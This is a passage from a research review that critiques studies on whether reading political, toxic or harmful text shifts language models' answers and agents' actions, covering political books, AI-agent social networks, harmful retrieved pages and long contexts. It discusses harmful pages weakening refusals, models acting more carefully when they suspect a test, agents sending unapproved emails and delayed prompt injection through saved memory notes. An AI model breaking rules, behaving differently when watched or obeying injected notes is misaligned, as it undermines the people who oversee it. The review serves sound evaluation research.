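The share of changed answers is a gross figure because it counts switches in either direction. Net change is the number of switches toward the text's politics minus the number away from it. If a model changes 14 of its 51 answers after reading a conservative book, the gross change is 27%. If seven of those answers became more conservative and seven more progressive, the net change is zero. If 12 became more conservative and two more progressive, the net change is 10 answers, or about 20 percentage points.

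Noise produces gross change but, on average, no net change. If the probability of each answer stays the same, a switch from support to opposition is exactly as likely as the reverse, however one-sided the model's views are. Getting 12 or more of 14 switches in the predicted direction by chance would happen less than 1% of the time. (That assumes independent questions, and here two of them ask about legalizing marijuana.)

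Geng and colleagues report that after reading, the models' stated answers consistently moved toward the politics of the text, and moved further after conservative texts than after progressive ones. They say this is probably because the models began with mostly progressive answers and so had more room to move right. The initial share of conservative answers ranged from about 18% in DeepSeek to 41% in Grok.

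Net change can also mislead, because a long text might make a model's answers more erratic whatever its subject. GPT-5 initially gave conservative answers to 21.6% of the questions. If reading any long text made it answer a fifth of the questions at random, that share would rise to about 27%. Researchers who measured only net change would then attribute the rise of nearly 6 points to a conservative book's politics, even though a geology textbook would have caused the same rise.

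This is why the experiment needs a repeat of the survey with no reading, to measure noise, and a neutral book of equal length with the same instructions, to measure the effect of long reading by itself. Varying the length of a political text can't replace the neutral book. For two conservative texts, the researchers found that longer extracts generally led to more changed answers, but those extracts also contained more conservative argument.

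The progressive texts are a partial substitute, since noise and erratic answers should affect both sets alike. The models also rated their agreement with each position from 0 to 100, and Geng and colleagues counted movement away from the model's original side as positive. The averages of their results for individual texts are below.

| Model | Answers changed, conservative texts | Answers changed, progressive texts | Rating change, conservative texts | Rating change, progressive texts |
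|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15.1% | 5.6% | +6.1 | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.5% | 9.3% | +13.6 | +2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.4% | 10.6% | +6.2 | +2.1 |
| Grok 4 | 34.2% | 20.2% | +37.4 | −0.2 |

For GPT-5, Claude and Grok, each of the seven conservative texts moved the ratings further than any of the seven progressive texts. If the two sets of texts were interchangeable, this split would occur by chance once in 3,432 tries for a given model. It is better evidence than the headline percentages that what the models read affected their answers. GPT-5 also changed only one answer in 51 after reading John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, so a long text doesn't always change many of its answers.

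The ratings can't show how far the progressive texts moved a model's answers. A model that moves left abandons some conservative answers, which counts as positive, and becomes firmer in its progressive ones, which counts as negative, so the two can cancel out. The texts also differ in more than politics. *Mandate for Leadership 2025* takes positions on current policy, while Burke wrote about events in 1789.

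Grok's tool choices show the same split, changing 48% of the time after conservative texts and 17% after progressive ones. This difference is not visible in the overall average. For Grok, at least, political reading seems to have affected actions as well as answers.

### The significance tests

The paper's second version, from November 2025, doesn't test models after they read a neutral book or retest them without any reading. In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), first author Jiayi Geng argues that p-values below 0.05 suggest the shifts are systematic. According to the article, models moved right after reading conservative texts and left after reading progressive ones, "rather than fluctuating randomly".

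The tests don't establish that. For each of four models, the paper tests whether the average share of answers that changed after a text is above zero. But noise alone makes that share greater than zero. The imaginary model that disagrees with itself 18% of the time would pass with a t-statistic above 10, given 14 texts and the 39 questions per text used in the test. Grok's t-statistic was 4.9. GPT-5 passed with p = 0.026 on a one-sided test, although its two-sided 95% interval just includes zero.

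A chi-square test on 2,184 answers gave a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²⁵. This shows that the four models changed their answers at different rates, which would also happen if some models were noisier than others.

The directional results, not the p-values, support the article's claim about direction, and they are fairly persuasive. A suitable test would first compare switches toward and away from the text's politics on each question, which needs no new experiment, and then compare the result with the same figure for a neutral book.

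### Removing the most relevant sentences

A conservative book might change a model's answer on immigration because it contains arguments about immigration, or because a long conservative text makes the model answer everything more conservatively. Geng and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with a masking experiment. They used an embedding model, which converts text into numbers, to score how close each sentence was in meaning to each survey topic. Then they replaced the 10, 50, 100 or 200 closest sentences with a placeholder and had the model being tested read the rest. They also gave that model only the closest sentences.

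The experiment covered two models, three texts from each side and ten of the survey questions. The table gives the share of answers that changed, with each figure based on about 30 answers.

| What the model read | Grok 4, conservative | Grok 4, progressive | DeepSeek V3.1, conservative | DeepSeek V3.1, progressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original text | 90.0% | 70.0% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| All but the 10 closest sentences | 86.7% | 73.3% | 16.6% | 10.0% |
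| All but the 200 closest sentences | 90.0% | 53.4% | 6.7% | 27.8% |
| Only the 10 closest sentences | 76.7% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Only the 200 closest sentences | 90.0% | 73.3% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Removing the sentences didn't reliably reduce the shift. The researchers conclude that the shift comes mainly from the broad framing of the whole text, and they compare it to emergent misalignment.

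The second half of the experiment fits that conclusion poorly. The paper reports that the closest sentences alone did not change answers as much as the full texts, but 200 of them changed as many of Grok's answers as the full conservative texts did, and slightly more than the full progressive texts did. Just ten sentences produced most of the effect. A book of 80,000 words has several thousand sentences, so removing 200 may leave plenty of others that make the same points. The relevant sentences could be enough to change Grok's answers even if no particular one is necessary.

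Alternatively, most of the differences in the table may be noise. DeepSeek's 16.7% is five answers out of 30, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 34%. Every other figure for DeepSeek with conservative texts is inside that interval or just below it, so masking could have halved the shift or done nothing. With progressive texts, its figure rises to 27.8% when 200 sentences are missing, which is hard to explain except by chance.

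Noise can't easily explain why Grok changed 90% of its answers on these ten questions, because even a model that answered by coin flip would change only about half. But in the main experiment, Grok changed at most 51% of its answers after any text, and at most 27.5% after a progressive one. Either these ten questions are among those where its answers change most easily, or the setup differed in some other way. If the researchers picked questions on which Grok had already changed its answer, some of its first answers may have been flukes, which it would be likely to change after reading almost any text.

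Repeating the experiment with all 51 questions and a hundred answers to each would show whether the ups and downs between masks persist. If framing rather than noise explains the changes, a text should also move answers in the direction of its politics on subjects it never mentions. Burke's book is useful for testing this because it doesn't mention insurance coverage for IVF.

A further test could hide the titles, which appeared at the top of each prompt and may have caused some of the changes. Claude's three largest shifts came after *The Conservative Mind*, *On Being Conservative* and *Conservatism*, and Grok's tool choices changed most after the same three. Gemini was an exception, changing only 4% of its answers after *On Being Conservative*. Another test could put one of these titles above the text of a geology textbook. If a model still moved to the right, the title would be causing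 part of the shift attributed to 80,000 words of argument.

### What the model wrote before answering again

In the reading condition, the model also had to write about the text. The prompt told it to summarize parts "that fully capture the spirit of the document", so when it took the survey again, its context included its own sympathetic summary as well as the book. It may have kept answering in the spirit of the document, much as GPT-4 may have filled in the anxiety questionnaire as the narrator of a traumatic story. Asking for a list of the chapter titles instead would still expose the model to the book but remove most of the encouragement to adopt its spirit.

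Geng and colleagues measured the answers immediately after the reading or research, and they leave open the question of how long the shift lasts. A simple way to start answering it would be to put an unrelated coding task between the book and the survey, with the book still in the context.

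## Toxic posts and toxic replies on a social network of AI agents

Agents on a social network for AI largely choose what they read, whereas researchers mostly made that choice in the studies described so far. On one such network, Chirper.ai, launched in 2023, people write a persona for an agent, which then posts, comments, follows and likes on its own. Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026), in *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, used Chirper.ai's records to study whether exposure to toxic posts makes agents more toxic.

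The researchers collected about 10.4 million posts and comments by some 75,000 agents and analyzed the roughly 8 million in English. The agents ran on old models. Nous-Capybara, an open-weight model with 34 billion parameters, generated 48% of the content, GPT-3.5 Turbo 35% and GPT-4 0.3%.

The records don't include what each agent saw. The researchers first assumed that agents see everything posted by the accounts they follow, but exposure measured this way had no meaningful correlation with what the agents liked or commented on. They therefore counted an agent as exposed to a post only if it had commented on that post.

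Coppolillo and colleagues used a classifier called Detoxify to score each text from 0 to 1, and labeled the highest-scoring 10% toxic. This may be a low bar, since *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) found that over 97% of content in an early sample from the platform was non-toxic at a threshold of 0.5. Coppolillo and colleagues report that their findings also hold at 0.5.

The table shows the Pearson correlations between the number of posts of each kind that an agent answered and the number of replies of each kind that it wrote (1 is a perfect match).

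| | Toxic posts | Non-toxic posts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies | 0.749 | 0.745 |
| Non-toxic replies | 0.957 | 0.977 |

Toxic replies were almost equally correlated with toxic and non-toxic posts, and toxic posts were more closely correlated with non-toxic replies than with toxic ones. All four figures probably reflect mainly how active each agent was. Suppose a tenth of the posts that agents answer are toxic, a tenth of their replies are toxic, and the two are unrelated. If the number of replies per agent has mean M and variance V, the correlation between toxic posts and toxic replies is

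V / (V + 9M)

With a mean of 50 replies and a standard deviation of 36, this gives 0.74 without any influence.

### A probability that can only rise

The main evidence on repeated exposure is a curve of the probability that an agent has written at least one toxic reply after answering a given number of posts. The probability rises steadily and reaches 1 at about 150 posts. Coppolillo and colleagues conclude that repeated interaction increases the risk.

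But the curve is cumulative, so an agent that has written one toxic reply counts as toxic from then on. If each reply is toxic with a fixed probability of 2%, then

P(at least one toxic reply in n) = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

The probability that an agent has written at least one toxic reply is 18% after 10 replies, 64% after 50 and 95% after 150, even though the agent is no more toxic at the end than at the start. The researchers report a highly significant upward trend, but this isn't evidence that agents become more toxic, because a cumulative probability can't fall.

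A more informative curve would show the share of replies that are toxic at each point, which in this example would stay at 2%. The curve should also follow the same agents throughout, because agents that write 150 replies may differ from those that stop after ten.

The researchers also found a higher curve for toxic posts than for non-toxic ones. It is unclear from the paper whether each curve counts all of an agent's toxic replies or only its toxic replies to that kind of post. If each counts all of them, the gap could arise because the agents being compared have answered different numbers of posts overall. When a tenth of posts are toxic, an agent that has answered 20 toxic posts has typically answered about 200 in total, while one that has answered 20 non-toxic posts has answered about 22. If every reply has the same fixed 2% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic reply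 is 98% for the first agent and 36% for the second. If each curve counts only replies to that kind of post, the gap means that toxic posts attract toxic replies more often.

The paper also reports that most toxic replies were to toxic posts, which suggests the same thing. If only a tenth of the answered posts were toxic, those posts received toxic replies at least nine times as often as the others. Activity alone can't produce that difference, but causes other than influence could.

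### Agents choose what they answer

In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) describe how Chirper.ai agents find posts. At each step, the software prompts the agent to choose an action, such as searching for a word, looking at trending posts or replying. An agent's persona can therefore affect both which posts it answers and how it writes.

Suppose 10% of agents have a provocative persona. Half of the posts they reply to are toxic, and 40% of their replies are toxic, whether or not the post is. For the other 90% of agents, 5% of the posts they reply to are toxic, and 2% of their replies are toxic, again regardless of the post. If all agents reply equally often, 22% of replies to toxic posts are toxic, compared with 4% of replies to non-toxic posts, even though no post has influenced any agent.

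Personas affect tone. In the simulated forum in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), agents with a "moderately toxic" trait wrote more toxic text than those with a "no toxicity" trait. To check whether personas explained their agents' toxic replies, Coppolillo and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge which personas called for toxic content. About 68% of the agents that wrote toxic replies had no such persona, which the researchers take as support for the role of exposure. But a persona such as "a sarcastic horror fan" can lead to toxic replies without asking for them. Coppolillo and colleagues also give no comparable figure for agents that never wrote a toxic reply.

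A shared topic could produce the same pattern. A post about a serial killer and a friendly comment on it may share words that raise both toxicity scores.

Coppolillo and colleagues count only posts that agents answered, a definition they call conservative because it misses posts that agents read but didn't answer. For measuring influence, however, the definition is a problem because it leaves out encounters in which a toxic post had no visible effect, and these may be common. *MoltNet* (2026), a study of a newer agent network called Moltbook, found that most hostile content received no reply and that most replies to the rest were neutral.

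### Two rates that are linked by their definitions

Coppolillo and colleagues also calculated two rates for each agent. The influence-driven rate is the share of toxic posts to which the agent gave a toxic reply. The spontaneous rate is the share of the agent's toxic replies that answered non-toxic posts. The two rates are negatively correlated (−0.814), which they interpret as a contrast between agents that react to toxicity and agents that produce it unprovoked.

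Much of this correlation could come from how the two rates are defined. An agent might answer 10 toxic and 90 non-toxic posts and write five toxic replies to the non-toxic ones. If it also writes one toxic reply to a toxic post, its influence-driven rate is 10% and its spontaneous rate is 83%. If it instead writes five toxic replies to toxic posts, both rates are 50%. The spontaneous rate falls even though the agent is just as toxic toward non-toxic posts. Dividing its toxic replies to non-toxic posts by the number of non-toxic posts it answered would avoid this problem.

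### Monitoring exposure as a warning sign

Standard classifiers could tell with about 87% accuracy whether an agent had ever written a toxic reply, using only the number of toxic posts it had answered. Always guessing "yes" would be right 61% of the time, since that is the share of agents that had written one. Coppolillo and colleagues argue that platforms could use this count as a simple early warning, because it requires no access to a model's weights, training data or prompts. They suggest dashboards that track exposure, logs for later audits, and quarantine for agents with unusually high exposure to toxic content.

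Counting the toxic posts an agent answers could help a moderator find toxic agents, even if exposure to those posts doesn't cause their toxicity. For example, an agent with a provocative persona may seek out hostile threads, and hiding the toxic posts wouldn't change its persona. The researchers' proposal to control the exposure of reactive agents therefore requires evidence that exposure causes their toxicity.

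The paper also doesn't compare its prediction result with one based on an agent's total number of replies, which might predict a toxic reply just as well, since more replies give the agent more chances to write one. It also doesn't describe counting only the toxic posts that came before an agent's first toxic reply. An early-warning system would have to predict later replies from past exposure, and do so better than simpler signs such as the agent's own earlier toxicity.

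### Field evidence from Moltbook

Moltbook resembles Reddit, and its agents run on OpenClaw, the framework used in the memory experiment described earlier. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, analyzed almost 1.5 million Moltbook comments. They found that 29.7% of replies to negative content were negative, compared with 19.7% when they randomly reassigned replies to different parent messages. Negative replies therefore cluster under negative content, but the reassignment also broke any match in topic or persona, which could explain some of the clustering. Most replies to negative content (53.4%) were neutral.

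*Form Without Function* (2026) reports that ten authors produced 20.5% of all toxic, manipulative or malicious content on Moltbook, so a few prolific accounts can have a large effect on figures for harmful content. Only 29.8% of toxic replies had the same toxicity label as the post above them, so many appeared under posts that weren't toxic.

In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied the language of 42 Moltbook communities to try to separate influence from selection. Newcomers' first posts were already more similar to those of the community they had joined (0.47) than to those of another chosen at random (0.34). Agents that stayed active for at least ten weeks generally didn't grow more alike. Communities could therefore become more uniform as their membership changed, even if no agent changed how it wrote. They cite a proof by Shalizi and Thomas that observational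 network data generally can't separate influence from the tendency of similar individuals to connect.

Some evidence from Chirper.ai suggests that agents influence each other. Hashemi and Macy found that agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow similar agents as would otherwise be expected, and that connected agents' posts became about six times as similar over a year. Similarity increased even among agents without a written persona. Chirper.ai agents have a memory of their past activity, which could allow influence to persist. But agents can also unfollow each other, so the connections that last may be those between agents that happened to grow more alike. A platform-wide change could also make connected agents more similar. Comparing them with unconnected pairs over the same months would reveal such an effect.

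### Comparing an agent with itself

Comparing each agent's replies before and after exposure removes stable differences between agents. A simple version is

toxicity of a reply = agent's own average + β × recent toxic exposure + noise

Here β is the change in toxicity after exposure. The agent's own average accounts for its persona and model as long as these stay the same.

Two 2026 studies of Moltbook used this approach, though neither measured toxicity. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, compared up to 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the same number it wrote afterwards. On average, the agent's posts didn't become more similar in meaning to the post it had commented on, and the results largely overlapped with those for randomly chosen posts from the same day.

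In *Emergent decentralized regulation in a purely synthetic society*, Manik and Wang (2026) examined whether agents used fewer instructions and other directive phrases after receiving a corrective reply. They compared each agent's next 5, 10 or 20 contributions with its other contributions. The estimated change was negative but not distinguishable from zero. Some agents may never have read the correction. In *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found that Moltbook agents returned to a discussion after a challenge 1.2% of the time, compared with 40.9% for people on Reddit.

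An agent may read a post but have nothing from it left in its context by the time it writes again. In the earlier OpenClaw experiment, false posts had no effect after a reset unless the agents had saved notes about them. A null result on Moltbook therefore doesn't show how an agent would behave with the post still in its context.

In a before-and-after comparison, an agent's new interest in a heated subject could explain both why it answered a toxic post and why its next replies were more toxic. Repeating the comparison with harmless posts on the same subject would help to rule this out.

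### Assigning what agents read

Experiments can avoid self-selection. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) simulated 200 matched pairs of Reddit-style threads. Instructions made the first replier hostile in one thread of each pair and constructive in the other. The later agents had the same neutral instructions in both threads.

With GPT-4o mini, hostility raised the average toxicity of the other agents' messages, on Detoxify's scale from 0 to 1, by 0.27 when those agents could see the whole thread and by 0.17 when they could see only the message they were answering. The averages include many harmless messages, but the most toxic 5% in the hostile version scored above 0.93 with the whole thread visible and above 0.89 with only one message visible.

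This is good evidence that a hostile message can cause hostile replies, so some of the link on Chirper.ai may well be causal. But the agents were continuing the same argument, and the experiment didn't test whether they became more hostile in an unrelated thread. The control reply was also constructive rather than neutral, which may have widened the gap.

*Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) put the five most toxic agents in a simulation with the least toxic one, and they became more toxic than they had been in the full population. Because the agents were the same, differences in persona can't explain the increase, although the smaller group may have changed the discussions in other ways.

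Random assignment can also show which parts of an agent's behavior a feed affects. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 448 trials across four topics and seven models. Agents that received a feed ranked by other agents' votes came to use more similar wording, but they didn't generally adopt the feed's opinions. The experiment introduced other agents' posts and their ranking together, so it can't separate the effects of the two.

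The simulated network in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) could be used to run a similar test for toxicity. Each post from an account that an agent doesn't follow has a 30% chance of becoming eligible for the agent's feed, and the software logs every post that the agent receives. Researchers could compare later posts in other threads by agents for whom a toxic post became eligible and agents for whom it didn't. This random selection doesn't depend on the agents' personas.

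## What the studies agree on, where they differ, and what else could explain them

Most of the evidence on exposure in language models comes from seven studies. They differ in nearly every feature relevant to an agent that comes across a harmful page during ordinary work.

| Study | Harmful text? | Related to the later task? | Met through a tool? | Matched harmless control? | Later action? | Other steps in between? |
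|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | No | No, a reply | No |
| Nawal and colleagues | Some pages | Yes, except in one condition | Yes | No | No, a reply | One or two questions, in one test |
| Zheng and colleagues | No | Loosely | In one test | Neutral text in the Reddit tasks only | A choice between two options | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Mostly not | In one test | In one test, but not the one with tools | No, a reply | No |
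| Ben-Zion and colleagues (groceries) | Upsetting | No | No | No | Yes, a purchase | At most a questionnaire |
| Geng and colleagues | No | Yes | In one condition | No, only texts with opposite politics | Yes, in simulated tasks | The model's own summary |
| Coppolillo and colleagues | Yes, if toxic | Yes | Yes, a social network | No | Yes, a public reply | No |

None of the seven studies combines harmful text on an unrelated subject in a tool output with a matched control and a later action that matters. Three come close. Liu and colleagues put harmful advice in tool outputs and then asked unrelated questions, but they had no control with safe advice in the same position and measured only written answers. Nawal and colleagues had models fetch harmful pages on unrelated subjects, but the next request was itself harmful. The grocery experiment ended in an unrelated action, but the agents didn't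 get the story from a tool.

Where the studies overlap, they agree that a text influences a model most when the model has a reason to use it. That reason was a subject shared with the task in the retrieval experiments and an instruction to imitate the text in the experiments with harmful advice. Ordinary passages also influenced most models less when they came from a tool than when the user provided them. The studies also agree that models differ greatly. The harmful examples that changed Gemini's answers had no effect on GPT-5.5, so a result from one model does not reliably predict the result from another.

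### Off-topic text with and without an effect

The studies disagree mainly about the effect of text unrelated to the task. Nawal and colleagues found that compliance with harmful requests was about the same with pages on unrelated subjects as with no page. Zheng and colleagues found that passages about everyday activities doubled the acceptance of false claims about wind energy compared with no text. Because these passages were harmless, the disagreement is about off-topic text in general rather than harmful text in particular.

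The two studies tested different models, though both included models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. In one study, acceptance of the false claims rose in all five models, by between 8.5 points in Gemma and 22.8 in Mistral. In the other, with unrelated pages, harmfulness rose in four of eight models and fell in the other four. The choice of models could explain why some effects were larger than others, but it doesn't easily explain why all five models in the first study moved in the same direction while the eight in the second split evenly.

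The two teams also had different standards for what counts as unrelated. Nawal and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether their pages were unrelated to each harmful request, and it confirmed this for 840 of 960 pairings. Zheng and colleagues told the model that wrote their passages to choose a setting outside wind energy, which doesn't rule out analogies. The sawmill passage meets that requirement despite its close parallel to the false claim about turbine oil.

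The wording also gave the models different ways to respond. In the retrieval study, a model could reply that an unrelated page didn't cover the request. In the wind-energy experiment, the passage was a separate message with no introduction, and the next message was a request to accept or reject a claim. The model had no way to say it was setting the passage aside, and it may have taken the passage as a hint.

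Another possible reason is how often a model gives the bad answer before exposure. Suppose a text multiplies the odds of a bad answer by 2.5. A model that gave the bad answer 14% of the time would then give it 29% of the time, while one that gave it 1% of the time would give it only 2.5%. Developers train models hard to refuse harmful requests, but probably not to reject false claims about gearbox oil.

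This can't be the whole explanation, because 28.7% of the replies to harmful requests were already at least moderately harmful even without a page, so the average had room to rise. Replies to individual requests may have had less room to change. Nawal and colleagues had the models write replies at temperature 0, so a model whose chance of refusing falls from 99% to 80% still refuses. Zheng and colleagues calculated the probability of each answer to the wind-energy claims, so they could detect even a small shift.

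The refusal probabilities that Nawal and colleagues measured in two Qwen models suggest this difference matters. An unrelated page lowered the average probability of opening with a refusal by only 6 percentage points in the smaller model and 13 in the larger. The average log-odds of refusal fell much more steeply, from 4.12 to 1.82 in the smaller model and from 5.22 to 2.09 in the larger. Log-odds are very sensitive to changes near certainty. A fall in probability from 99.5% to 95% lowers the log-odds by about 2.3 but rarely changes what a model does.

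Unrelated pages may therefore have weakened these refusals without reversing many of them. The evidence is limited because the test used only requests where a related page had already made the reply more harmful, and the initial refusals of those requests were probably unusually firm.

The two results most likely differ because some wind-energy passages were not really off-topic and because one team's measure could detect shifts that the other's could not.

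### Longer contexts

Adding a page also makes the context longer, and length alone can change how a model performs. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put filler between the facts of a problem and the question about them. They also asked the models to recite the problem word for word, to check that the models could still find it. With about 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than with the short versions.

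Distracting filler can't fully explain this, because accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space. It fell even when the researchers blocked the models from attending to the filler, which left only the distance between the facts and the question changed. In that test, Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list fell from 97% to 47% at 30,000 tokens.

Blank filler generally lowered scores less for larger closed models. GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any of the four tasks. Claude appeared to lose 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions, but its reported results for coding and adding numbers are identical at every length, so the table may contain a copying error.

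A longer context can also make agents refuse more or less often. *When Refusals Fail* tested agents on harmful tasks with up to 200,000 random tokens after the task description. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only to about half its original level according to the results section. At that length Grok also failed at harmless tasks, so it may have stopped working properly rather than become more willing to do harm. GPT-5 refused most requests at every length tested.

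In that study, filler lowered performance more when it came after the task description than before it, and an agent's tool outputs also come after the user's request. On harmful tasks, GPT-4.1-nano scored best with coherent text as filler, worse with random tokens and worst with descriptions of other tasks. A control made of random tokens would therefore be a poor match for a web page, even at the same length.

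Among the seven studies, length is the most serious problem for the political reading by Geng and colleagues, which ran to 80,000 words and had no neutral book for comparison. Length explains little of the effect of related pages on refusals, because unrelated pages of the same length left most refusals in place. Even when two pages are the same length, the contexts can differ in length by the time the agent decides about the email, for example if it writes a long warning about the fraud thread and nothing about the control page.

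### Suspicion of a test

A model may take a vivid harmful page as a sign that someone is testing it, and then behave more carefully than it would at work. This could hide a real effect. Suppose an agent sends the unapproved email in 8% of runs after the control page, and in 14% of runs after the fraud thread if it takes the thread as genuine. If it suspects a test in 40% of the runs with the thread and never sends the email in those, the overall rate is

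0.6 × 14% + 0.4 × 0% = 8.4%

The experiment would then find almost no effect, even though the thread makes an unsuspecting agent much more likely to send the email. More runs wouldn't help. A matched control wouldn't either, because the agent recognizes the test by the harmfulness of the page.

Zheng and colleagues told their models that they were "completing a controlled evaluation task". The same instruction appeared in every condition, including the no-text baseline, so it can't by itself explain why the passages changed the models' choices. But the models might have chosen differently without it.

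Models may also recognize a test from familiar questions. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* took its main questions from an established set, then repeated the comparison with 35 questions from other sources. The gap between examples and documents was 51 to 68 percentage points across four layouts, larger than with the original questions. Gemini's behavior after the harmful examples therefore doesn't depend on that one set. The near-zero rates after documents are harder to interpret, because a model that recognized a test could also produce them. The replacement questions could have been recognizable too, since they were public and designed to bring out particular traits.

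### What the judge sees

If a judge model reads the harmful page along with the agent's reply, it may score the reply more harshly than it would score the same words after a harmless page. A test in the retrieval study shows how surrounding text can affect a verdict, although Nawal and colleagues ran it for another purpose. They gave 577 web pages to Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and presented each page as if it were an assistant's reply.

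| What came before the page | Pages flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.6% |
| A harmful request | 86.1% |
| A request to summarize the page | 35.0% |

The pages were identical in all three conditions. Some of the difference is reasonable, because a text can be harmless as a summary and harmful as an answer to a criminal's question. But when the classifier had flagged the request alone and judged the page safe, it still flagged 78.2% of the combinations. A judge that reads an agent's whole trajectory could likewise flag an ordinary email because a fraud thread appears above it.

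Hiding the page from the judge may not be enough. In another test, the same classifier saw only the harmful request and the model's reply. Its false-positive rate was 7–9% for replies written without a page and 21–25% for replies written after the model had fetched one. The replies written after a fetch probably contained more detail about the harmful subject, which would make acceptable ones look worse.

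Nawal and colleagues used GPT-4o for their main scores and checked them against human annotators and a second model. The annotators, who weren't told the condition, rescored 400 replies and agreed with GPT-4o fairly well (a kappa of 0.74). Gemini 2.5 Pro rescored about 800. The two models disagreed on whether 65 of these replies were at least moderately harmful, but neither was consistently harsher (the split was 33 to 32). These checks make a large bias in the scores less likely, but two models can share a bias, and annotators can often guess the condition when a reply mentions the page.

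Judges can also be too lenient. The judge that Liu and colleagues used missed many misaligned answers in runs where examples or an instruction encouraged the model to continue the harmful pattern. Such errors can make the difference between conditions look smaller than it is.

### Runs that end early

An agent that reads a harmful page may refuse to continue. If researchers calculate the rate of bad decisions only among the runs that reach the decision, the page has changed which runs they count.

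Suppose 100 runs consist of 50 careful ones, which never send the unapproved email, and 50 careless ones, which send it 16% of the time. After the control page, all 100 reach the decision and eight send the email. After the fraud thread, half of the careful runs stop before reaching the decision. Eight of the remaining 75 runs send the email, so the rate rises from 8% to 10.7%, although no run became more likely to send it. If researchers count all 100 runs, the rate is 8% in both conditions, but that figure doesn't show that 25 users never got their report, so both rates are needed.

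*CONSCIENTIA* (2026) studied language-model agents in a simulated New York City and found that they became safer over successive generations of training. The average length of their runs and the amount of backtracking stayed fairly stable, which suggests that the agents had not just learned to stop early or hardly move.

The exposure studies also have missing and incomplete runs. A provider's safety filter affected one of the 24 organizational tasks for Claude, so Zheng and colleagues dropped that task and compared Claude's conditions on the other 23. Dropping one task is harmless, but if filters often blocked runs with harmful text, the remaining tasks would be the milder ones. In the retrieval study, 47% of Llama's outputs after fetching a page were just further tool calls. Nawal and colleagues kept these in the average, so it mixes finished answers with runs that never reached one. Liu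 and colleagues kept incoherent replies in the total and counted them as not misaligned, so incoherence alone could not make a condition look worse.

### How long an influence lasts

Most of the seven studies measured behavior immediately after the model read the material. The main exception is the retrieval test that put one or two unrelated questions between the page and the harmful request. The average effect barely faded, but the models differed. After two questions, Llama's replies were 0.38 points less harmful on the five-point scale than with no questions in between, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's replies were 0.17 points more harmful. The final request referred back to the page, so the test doesn't show whether an influence lasts when nobody mentions the page again.

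Agents can also break a safety rule they received many turns earlier even when every message since then has been harmless, as Shen, Zhang and colleagues found in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026). GPT-5.5 did so at a rate of 11.5% in their experiments. If an agent reads a fraud thread and later ignores an early instruction to ask before emailing outsiders, the thread isn't necessarily the cause.

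They also prove a result about how this risk builds up. Let hₜ be the probability that the agent breaks the rule at step t, given that it has not broken it before. The probability that it gets through n steps safely is

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ) ≤ exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ))

If the sum of these probabilities grows without limit, the chance that the agent never breaks the rule is zero. This happens when the risk per step is constant or shrinks as slowly as 1/t. If the risk shrinks as fast as 1/t², the sum stays finite and the agent may never break the rule.

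Real runs end, so the gradual buildup of risk matters more than the limit it approaches. With a constant risk of 0.3% per step, an agent has an 11.3% chance of breaking the rule within 40 steps and a 16.5% chance within 60. A harmful page that only made the agent take 60 steps instead of 40, perhaps to look for better sources, would raise the violation rate by about 5 percentage points without making any single step riskier.

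Removing text from an agent's context generally removes its direct influence, except through anything the agent has copied elsewhere. Du and colleagues tested a remedy that illustrates this with harmless filler. A Mistral model solved 70.6% of math problems with no essays in the prompt, but only 35.5% with 26,250 tokens of essays added. When it first copied the relevant text out of the longer prompt and then answered in a new one without the essays, it solved 66.7%.

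Summaries remove less of the effect, at least when they keep the subject that matters for the next request. Nawal and colleagues tested summaries that recorded each page's topic, claims and stance, and most of the pages' effect remained. An agent summarizing its progress on a report about a payment company has little reason to keep the fraud thread in that much detail, so its summary may remove more.

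Selecting passages by relevance could have opposite effects depending on whether the task calls for the harmful material. In another test, the software passed on only the five passages from each page that best matched the harmful request, and average harmfulness hardly changed (2.62 instead of 2.66). The selection kept the material the request needed. If the next task is to tidy a folder of old files, the same method should leave out most of the fraud thread.

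Memory files can carry material into later sessions, but the kind of material matters. In the OpenClaw experiment, planted posts with false advice misled later answers only when someone had prompted the agent to save notes. The posts contained no commands to the agent, so the false information itself caused the harm. If an agent instead saves the line "always copy reports to this address" and obeys it a week later, that is a delayed prompt injection, and it would work just as well on a pleasant page.

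Innocent carry-over from a harmful page would differ from both. The agent might save a note such as "found a thread on tricking elderly customers, not useful", which contains no command and no fact relevant to its next task. This would count as an exposure effect only if the agent later handled someone's files differently than it would after saving a similar note about a thread on garden tools. None of the seven studies made this comparison. The result could also depend on how the memory works, because an agent that loads its whole memory file at the start of every session will see the note each time, while one that looks up only notes related to the current task may never see it again.

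## Standards for a credible claim about exposure

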